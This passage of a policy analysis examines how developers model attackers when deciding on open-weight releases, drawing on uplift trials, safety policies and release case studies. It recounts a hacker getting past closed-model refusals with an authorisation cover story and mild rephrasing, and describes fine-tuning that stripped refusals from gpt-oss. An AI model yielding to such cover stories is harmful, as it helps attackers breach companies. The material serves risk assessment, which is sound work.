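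### Problems with profiles

Five attributes have five tiers each and one has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles for each kind of harm. Many are implausible, such as a lone person with several large facilities, and Zhang allows ranges like T1 to T3 where the details are uncertain. Even so, developers have to choose the few profiles they can test.

Most profiles also can't be ranked against each other. One attacker is clearly more capable than another only if the first scores at least as high on every attribute. The graduate researcher is ahead on domain knowledge and time, but the criminal group is ahead on the other four attributes, so neither ranks above the other. If every combination of attribute levels were equally common, only about 10 percent of pairs could be ranked. Real attributes tend to rise together, so the true share is probably higher.

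This limits how many attacker profiles a reassuring test result can rule out. Suppose a developer finds that neither of Zhang's two example actors, the researcher and the group, could carry out a given cyberattack with the model. That rules out the 48 profiles that are no higher than the researcher on every attribute and the 216 that are no higher than the group. Sixteen profiles are in both sets, so the two tests together rule out 248 profiles, about 2 percent of the total.

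Even that inference assumes that a higher tier is never a disadvantage, although C3 may be worse than C1 for a secret project. It is also about what attackers can do, not how much they gain from the model. An expert who could already carry out the attack may gain almost nothing, while someone with less training gains a great deal.

A developer that can choose which profiles to test could pick only those the model was unlikely to help. Zhang would therefore have developers commit to their profiles in advance by listing them in their published safety policies, and explain in each model's documentation how the tests reflected all six attributes. An outside auditor would check both. A public registry could also record the profiles before anyone knew the results, much as economists register trials. These measures would not guarantee a good choice of profiles, but they would make it easier to spot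 when a developer had chosen profiles to get a favorable result.

Zhang's profile leaves out motive because it includes only capacities that would help an attacker. OASIS's *STIX 2.0 Draft 1 Objects*, an early draft of the threat-intelligence standard, had separate vocabularies for motivation, resources and sophistication. Motive matters here because a model might change it. CSET points out that the mere belief that chatbots make biological weapons more accessible could attract people who had assumed such weapons were beyond them. More of these people might then try, even though their profiles would be unchanged.

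The taxonomy also lacks a rule for release. Zhang leaves the question of acceptable risk to future work and does not estimate how many people fit each profile or how many of them would attack. Without those numbers, a developer who learns that a model helps the graduate researcher but not the criminal group cannot tell whether to publish it.

The taxonomy has had little validation so far. Zhang assessed it against 13 conditions from a standard method for developing taxonomies and judged that it met them all, but did not report having other analysts code the same attackers. The two worked examples suggest that analysts might disagree, because three of the twelve codes are questionable. The researcher has little experience beyond consumer AI products, which seems to fit S1, but is coded S2, the level for someone who runs their own models. The group has "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure,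 but is coded S3, the advanced tier, and I3, the level for infrastructure the attacker controls.

The first of these matters for open weights, because an S1 researcher depends on a host, while an S2 researcher can work in private.

Zhang's own comparison with ratings of companies' environmental and social records shows why a shared list of attributes may not be enough to make ratings consistent. The scores of six rating agencies had correlations of 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes they covered accounted for 38 percent of the divergence, so most of it would have remained if all six had used the same list. A useful next step would be to give several analysts the same descriptions of attackers and see how often they choose the same tiers.

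### Levels for security, profiles for testing

The two approaches can work together because they serve different purposes. OC levels can guide how well a developer protects its weights, which requires an ordered scale of break-in skill, while profiles can guide tests of what people could do with the weights. Google already separates the two informally in its argument about OC3.

A developer would give each attacker both a profile and an OC level. It can't work out the level from the profile, since a microbiologist's six attributes don't include skill at hacking. For example, a developer with SL2 security might want to know whether publishing a model would newly empower the graduate researcher. It would test the model with trained microbiologists under the researcher's constraints, and check whether an older model would have helped as much. It would also use the researcher's OC level to judge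 whether they could have stolen the weights if the model hadn't been published. At OC1, the researcher would probably have failed. An OC3 gang might well have succeeded, so publication might not newly empower it, even if the model helped it more.

Profiles can also provide a limited kind of threshold. A developer could look for the weakest profile that can complete a harmful task, first without the model and then with it. Suppose the task requires [S1, P4, C2, I3, F3, T5] without the model and [S1, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] with it. The model lowers every requirement except AI skill, which was already at the minimum, so more people can complete the task.

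The comparison is harder when one requirement falls and another rises. A model might let a P3 scientist do the work of a P4 scientist, but only after someone has fine-tuned it, which takes S4 skills. The developer would then have to estimate how many P3 scientists can fine-tune the model themselves or are likely to find a copy that someone else has modified.

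## Evidence on which attackers gain most

Google's argument about OC3 depends on the common claim that people with few resources gain the most from a capable model. The evidence comes from expert estimates, controlled trials and a few real attacks. In a hacking trial that compared novices with more technical people, the novices gained more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the trials compared amateurs with gangs or states.

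### Estimates for nine cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with an attacker at one of RAND's levels. They calculated the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They considered attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best models of October 2025, and attackers with an AI model that can solve every task in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 models solved just over half of the Cybench tasks and an eighth of the BountyBench tasks.

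Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The table shows how the models of October 2025 changed the estimates.

| Scenario | Expected harm per year | Chance that an attack succeeds |
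|---|---|---|
| OC1: phishing and altered invoices | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine | Higher |
| OC2: data theft using bought passwords | Higher | Not higher |
| OC2: stealing passwords to sell | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: flooding a service with traffic | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: ransomware against small companies | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: ransomware against large companies | Lower | Higher |
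| OC4: sabotage of small infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC4: sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC5: espionage | Lower | Not higher |

Only the top and bottom rows seem to support the claim, since the amateur gained most and the top-priority state operation gained nothing. Between them, both OC4 scenarios rose, and the two OC3 ransomware scenarios moved in opposite directions. Murray and colleagues concluded that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more.

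Even the two falls may not be real. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which can lower an average by itself. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 60, which gives an average of 16.8. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 8 and 16, the average falls to 12 even though the expert expects AI to help.

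The phishing result is also shaky, because neither hacking test covers social engineering. The simulated experts had to infer how well a model would write deceptive emails from how well it solved hacking puzzles. They did have a sensible reason to expect a large effect, since models can already research targets and write personalised messages.

A more basic problem is that each level is paired with its own kinds of attack. OC1 appears only with phishing and OC5 only with espionage, so the results can't separate the effect of being an amateur from the effect of AI on phishing. A fair comparison would have attackers at different levels try the same attack on the same target.

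Murray and colleagues also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense in a model of existing crime, but it can exclude newly empowered actors, who could not do serious harm before. They recognise this problem and give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody at that skill level attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it cannot represent an increase. The models therefore estimate how much more harm existing kinds of attacker might do, but largely miss new kinds of attacker.

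The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts put the most likely harm with October 2025 models at $103 million a year, with a 90 percent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases in the same scenario, in some cases more than ten times as large. If simulated experts underestimate some levels more than others, the order of the scenarios could change. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help compare risks and set priorities.

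The order could also change as models improve. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought 2025 models could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to solve both hacking tests probably could. Amateurs may have benefited earlier because phishing requires a less capable model.

### From total uplift to the effect of a release

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypassed a closed model's safeguards or because they used a modified open one. This assumption suits open-weight models well, but they assess uplift relative to a world without useful AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how much of that uplift attackers already have.

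Suppose full access multiplies an attacker's expected harm by U, and the attacker already has full access to an equally capable closed model with probability a. Publishing the weights then adds

(1 − a) × (U − 1)

times the baseline harm. If U is 3 and attackers get around the closed model's safeguards 90 percent of the time, publication adds 0.2 times the baseline. If they succeed only 20 percent of the time, it adds 1.6 times the baseline, eight times as much. The same uplift estimate can therefore support quite different decisions, depending on how well closed models' safeguards work against each tier. Murray and colleagues left this probability out because determined attackers could already get around most safeguards.

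### A hacking trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how AI affects less skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of their 157 participants access to AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants worked on three complete attack chains, made up of challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

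AI had little measurable effect on whether people completed a whole attack, and most estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this result was not statistically significant either.

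A trial with 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) would give little information about whether an 18-point gain for novices differs from a 5-point gain for technical participants. Suppose AI raised completion from 30 to 48 percent for novices and from 60 to 65 percent for technical participants. These group sizes and starting rates are invented. The 95 percent interval for the novices' gain would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points. The interval for the difference between the two gains would run from −17 to 43 points, so the data would be compatible with technical participants gaining more.

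The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. This suggests that an open-weight model could bring new people into hacking even if it rarely helps them complete an attack. Some of them might keep learning for longer than a trial lasts.

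Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and a fifth of all those with AI needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. A copy of an open model without safeguards would rarely refuse, so the same people would probably have worked faster with one. It is less clear whether they would have completed more attacks, because most people without AI failed the harder chains, and refusals may not have been what stopped the participants with AI.

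### How the difficulty of a task affects the result

The choice of task can determine which tier seems to gain most. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Novices and technical people then benefit equally when measured by odds, but their gains in percentage points are quite different.

| Task | Novices, without and with AI | Technical people, without and with AI | Larger gain |
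|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% to 43% | 80% to 92% | Novices, by 23 points to 12 |
| Hard | 1% to 3% | 20% to 43% | Technical people, by 23 points to 2 |

AI helps people most when they would have narrowly failed the task without it. Most technical people would have succeeded at the easy task anyway, so they have little room to improve, and AI isn't enough for novices to complete the hard one.

This may be why the novices in Aguirre and colleagues' trial did comparatively well on the easiest chain. It also means their result doesn't carry over to harder attacks, where a release might mainly help people with some training. For a developer worried about attacks on power grids, an experiment in which amateurs complete a beginner's exercise is weak evidence about who would benefit.

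### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory involved only novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

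The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used as a stand-in for more dangerous ones. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed them. The difference means very little, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't help.

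Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also finished the task about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

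The trial provides little evidence on which tier gains most. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI on how well participants grew cells, and found no clear sign that it did. But they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so participants' experience varied little and none were trained microbiologists, who might gain more on the harder tasks because they can already do the routine work.

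The conditions were close to those of an open-weight release in that the developers' safety classifiers, separate programs that block harmful exchanges, were switched off, although the models may still have refused some requests. Open models of the time also did about as well on tests. Zhang cites an August 2025 test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3, one of the models participants could use. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice with a laboratory could have done with a good open model in 2025.

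An amateur with OC1's $1,000 budget would face obstacles that Hong and colleagues removed from their trial. Most amateurs don't have a laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, materials and inventory, and they acknowledge that participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain anything themselves. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

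### Why written tests give a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who proposed threat actor profiles) found a much larger effect. It tested novices on eight sets of written and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one each and under one of these conditions. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

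With AI, novices' adjusted accuracy in the study rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory sequence by 4.16, success would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 23 percent. Hong and colleagues observed 5.2 percent, and the upper end of their 95 percent interval corresponds to about 17 percent. Their trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but any benefit was probably smaller than in the written study.

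This is partly because laboratory work takes physical skill. People have to keep samples sterile and judge whether cells look healthy, skills that are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than in a written test, where a wrong answer loses the marks for only one question. A wrong ingredient can ruin days of work and block every later step. Models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

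Novices also struggled to use the models well in the written study, where models working alone often beat novices who had their help. On a molecular biology test, the models averaged 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes relied on the models too little. Someone who can't judge the model's answers may reject correct ones or follow wrong ones. In the laboratory, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

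One exception in the written study was a long virology problem on which people with AI did no better than those without it (53 and 58 percent). Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, which the researchers think provided much of the help that AI would otherwise have given. The result is uncertain because they accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to help. AI may add less marginal risk when someone already has the right source.

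The written study doesn't show whether novices gain more from AI than experts do. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four written tests that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. With AI, the experts might have improved as much or more. A developer also needs to know how far ahead the experts would be with the same model.

### One hacker and at least 14 companies

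Trials can't reproduce an attacker who has weeks to spend and a real incentive to succeed, but a case from 2026 gives some idea of what such a person can do. The security researchers OALABS obtained the working files of a lone hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the hacker gave vague instructions, and the models looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* adds that he used Claude Code and Codex, the two developers' coding agents.

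He was careless as well as unskilled. He edited his CV on the hacked server he was using to launch attacks, which gave the researchers his full name, location and education history. His skill would probably place him at OC1 on RAND's scale, but few people would expect an OC1 attacker to be able to break into 14 companies.

The case is good evidence that current AI can make an amateur dangerous, but much weaker evidence that amateurs gain most. Nobody knows how many companies he would have breached without AI, or how many he tried and failed to breach. He was also discovered because he was careless, so cases discovered this way will tend to involve amateurs even if skilled attackers gain just as much.

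The case doesn't show that open weights would have helped him either. The files covered more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work, and when a model objected, he repeated the claim in milder language. Publishing an equally capable model would not have newly empowered him under the third test, because he already had an adequate substitute.

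His experience was quite different from that of the participants with AI in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of whom met refusals. The difference may come from what people asked for and how they phrased it. If a simple cover story is enough to get past refusals, safeguards on closed models may do little against hackers at any tier who know to use one. The written biology study offers similar evidence. Almost 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, although some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

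Uren argues that the hacker could easily have automated his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on local hardware, but nobody seems to have tested this. Uren also writes that open models speed up expert users' work, but that attackers can't simply ask them to run fully automated campaigns. Both this and the claim about Qwen may be true, because the hacker's attacks were only partly automated and often straightforward. But if open models need more guidance than the closed ones he used, they would initially help people with more skill than he had.

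An open-weight release could still matter to someone like him, because a closed model's developer might learn to recognise his cover story or ban his account after the first victim complained.

### Reports from the NCSC and others

The NCSC's report of November 2026 is more directly relevant to open weights, because the agency named cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed models as reasons attacks now cost less. According to Martin, Artex is the attack framework that has attracted the most attention. It was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

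The agency does not give separate figures for open models and resold access, so nobody can tell how many of these attackers would have had to stop without open models. Resold access is a less reliable substitute because the developer can cut off the accounts behind it.

The NCSC found that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, but this also doesn't establish which tier gains most. A typical attacker can presumably already break into a poorly defended company, so AI lets them carry out more attacks in less time. A less skilled attacker, however, may be getting in for the first time. The report does not sort attackers by skill, so it can't show how many of the new attacks came from each group.

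In its earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that most threat groups outside the most advanced were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also thought that releasing capable open models probably made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools. If so, some of the first to benefit are people who can build tools, and amateurs benefit later when they download or buy the results.

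Evidence from closed developers probably overrepresents less careful attackers. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's data on misuse, points out that Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. The data still includes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform, so amateurs are not the only ones who benefit.

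If skilled attackers do prefer open models for secrecy, a release gives them privacy, a benefit that no trial has measured because participants don't need to hide from the developer. An intelligence agency or criminal gang may accept a somewhat weaker model to keep the developer from seeing its work.

### Tests that would compare the tiers

None of the trials assigned participants to OC levels, and their groups fit RAND's scale poorly. OC1 attackers have some limited professional expertise in information security, so a complete novice may fall below the bottom of the scale. The technical participants in Aguirre and colleagues' trial may be closer to OC1 or OC2. Hong and colleagues' participants had less relevant skill than OC1 attackers, but they had eight weeks and a laboratory far beyond an OC1 budget. None of the trials studied a ten-person team with its own attack infrastructure.

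All three trials also used closed models from 2025, which are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If open models are still six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the best ones in December 2026 roughly match closed models from May or June, after that jump. The trials may therefore understate what people can do with weights that anyone can already download. The NCSC has since published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

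A better trial would give people at several skill levels the same tasks, some easy enough for novices and others hard enough to challenge professionals. It would divide each level into three groups: one without AI, one with a closed model and its safeguards, and one with a modified open model. Comparing the last two groups would show what open weights add at each skill level, which none of the existing trials measured.

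Such a trial would need about 1,850 participants, assuming roughly half completed the task, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point difference between novices' and technical people's gains, like the one on Aguirre and colleagues' easiest chain. That is nearly twelve times as many as took part, even with only two skill levels and two groups at each. Measuring progress through many small steps, as Hong and colleagues did, could reduce the number because people who don't finish still provide information.

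Even a trial of that size could not cover the top of RAND's scale because, as Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic experiment in which OC5 actors attack espionage targets. To judge how much states would gain, developers will have to keep relying on expert estimates and whatever intelligence agencies choose to share.

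## Attacker tiers in actual release decisions

In release decisions, developers make assumptions about the attacker when they set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, design its tests, and compare it with what people can already use. They seldom use RAND's levels to describe this attacker. Most write their own description, often just a couple of adjectives.

### How developers name attackers

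Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers for CBRN threats or cyberattacks. The table paraphrases the descriptions from eight others.

| Developer | Attackers named for CBRN threats | Attackers named for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Someone moderately skilled, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks |
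| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None |
| G42 | An individual with introductory biology experience | "A determined actor" |
| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
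| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None, but it compares the model with teams of human experts |
| Microsoft | People with low skill, medium skill (a science or engineering education) or a relevant PhD | People with low or low-to-medium skill; well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background; experts | Professional hackers |

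Most of these companies keep their best models closed. Zhang points out that DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have disclosed little about the attackers they have in mind, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

The wording changes often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the versions in force four months earlier. Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold then referred to "moderately resourced state programs", but by April it referred to expert-backed teams, which need not belong to a state. In the same month as the survey, Google replaced the version that Zhang quotes but kept the phrase about low- to medium-resourced actors.

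Magic, a company that builds coding models, gives the most specific description of an attacker. One of its thresholds is reached when a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. On RAND's scale, this person is at OC1 or OC2 for headcount and skill but at OC3 for time and money. Few students have $1 million, so the description is better suited to specifying a test than to describing a likely attacker. The sum also buys more computing each year. It bought 2,000 agent runs of 100 million tokens at RAND's 2024 token price, and buys about 37,000 at the Kimi K3.1 Pro prices given earlier.

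The policies differ on whether helping novices or helping experts makes a model more dangerous. According to METR's extracts, OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices create known biological threats, and reserves its top rating, Critical, mainly for models that help experts create dangerous new ones. Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives an expert some help with a known CBRN threat, but gives its top rating to a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that helped novices make a known weapon could therefore get Microsoft's top rating but not OpenAI's.

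On RAND's scale, attackers in a higher tier are always harder to defend against. When the concern is misuse, though, a model that helps a lower tier may be more dangerous, because that tier contains more people.

### Two attackers in one policy

In the phrases Zhang quotes, only Google refers to RAND's levels, in an argument about OC3 that concerns theft. METR found that 11 of the 12 policies include commitments to secure the weights, and nine include thresholds for dangerous capabilities. RAND's scale suits the security commitments, in which developers plan against increasingly sophisticated thieves. For misuse, developers use looser terms such as "novice" and "low-skilled".

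It is reasonable to define separate attackers for theft and misuse, since the person who steals a model may not be the one who misuses it. But when a developer considers publishing the weights, it no longer needs to prevent theft, so it sets aside its careful definition of the thief and bases the decision on a vague definition of the misuser.

Suppose four science graduates have $200,000 and six months. The developer's security staff would place them in OC3 because they exceed the OC2 limits, and SL3 security would probably keep them from stealing the model. The staff who test for misuse might treat the same group as people with "basic technical backgrounds" and test the model with a few students for an afternoon. Both teams would have followed the policy without checking what the group could do with the model, given $200,000 and six months. If the developer then published the model, the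 group could download what the developer's security was designed to keep from them.

A developer could avoid this by stating a headcount, budget and duration for the attackers in its misuse thresholds, as Magic partly does. It could then check whether its security had been keeping those attackers out.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had previously mostly reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are of little help in predicting how a model will behave after an attacker retrains it.

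"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, a seven-figure computing budget, the ability to collect specialised data, and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This limit makes sense for a release decision, because anyone who can build a comparable model already has a substitute.

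The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

The biology training helped, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. It still beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. In tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

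The hacking training barely made a difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models tested, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

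OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and another open model matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little marginal risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They cautioned that the results were noisy and that a series of releases could reach the High threshold even if no single release stood out. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, which offers some protection against this gradual increase.

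The margin was not large. A month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High for biology.

OpenAI's attacker doesn't fit well on RAND's scale. A seven-figure computing budget suggests OC4, but OC4 also means about 100 people and the resources of a state, and this attacker needs neither. RAND's levels also don't cover skill at reinforcement learning. Among Tse and colleagues' four types of actor, the attacker falls somewhere between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

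### Whether the strongest attacker covers the others

If an attacker with millions of dollars can't get a model to do something, an amateur with the same model is very unlikely to manage it. A developer can therefore use a clearly negative result from the strongest attacker to rule out weaker attackers. OpenAI's simulated network attacks came close to such a result in 2025.

A positive result is harder to interpret. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to novices, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that few novices could have assembled their training data, and they treat the outcome as an upper limit on what novices might gain. If the fine-tuned model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would still have needed to determine whether novices were likely to obtain such a model and whether they could use it.

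The right comparison with other open models also depends on the attacker. A wealthy attacker can fine-tune an older model too, while an amateur uses models as downloaded. In an invented example, an older model scores 30 on a test as downloaded and 58 after expensive fine-tuning, and a new model scores 45 and 60. The new release adds 2 points for the wealthy attacker and 15 for the amateur, so a developer who considered only the strongest attacker would report almost no marginal risk.

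Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which probably exaggerated what the release added for a wealthy attacker. An amateur's gain depends more on how the models compare without expensive training. That comparison was also reassuring except on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models. A trained biologist with little money might want this kind of help most.

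The study also shows how a developer can misjudge which attackers the need for many attempts will deter. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. They thought well-resourced attackers might manage this in private, for instance on open-source code, but that it would probably deter anyone trying to avoid detection on a live system. Being able to work in private matters more here than having money. If each attempt cost 28 cents, AISI's later estimate per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 367 attempts would cost $103. AISI used different tasks, but an amateur could afford even several times that amount.

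### Lower thresholds for open models

A release reaches every type of actor, and Tse and colleagues give two further reasons for setting lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. First, nobody controls where people run an open model or what they connect it to. Second, a closed developer can test its system as users encounter it, with filters and monitoring in place, while an open developer has to consider the most capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. It may therefore be acceptable to offer a model as a service but not to release it for download.

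They don't specify how much lower the thresholds should be. They want developers to weigh a model's capabilities, likely users and likely settings against society's resilience, including how good its cyber defences are and whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. A capability could be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later if defences improve faster than attackers do.

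The result of this assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm | Publishes the weights in full |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protective measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
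| Red | The model crosses a line that marks an unacceptable outcome, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones the release |

The condition for the green zone is demanding because developers can't rely on refusals that people can remove. A closed developer can keep a risky model in the yellow zone indefinitely, behind identity checks and filters. Publishing the weights removes these controls and leaves only safety training, which downloaders can usually undo. So a staged release that ends in full publication makes sense only if something improves in the meantime, or if tests show that the model was in the green zone from the start.

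### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped write these recommendations, had to make such a decision in August 2026. It had published no safety framework for its previous model, GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones, which left the decision to the company.

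On 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A small group of partners got access first. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before.

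Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Z.AI's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, about a seventh of what Kimi K3 needs, so Tse and colleagues' point that large models are expensive to run applies less to Z.AI's release.

Two of Z.AI's precautions did little to restrict the attackers most likely to gain from downloading the model. Z.AI said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, but it can enforce this only on its own service, not on other people's machines. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. That requirement applies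 to some of the largest technology companies, but not to gangs or lone hackers.

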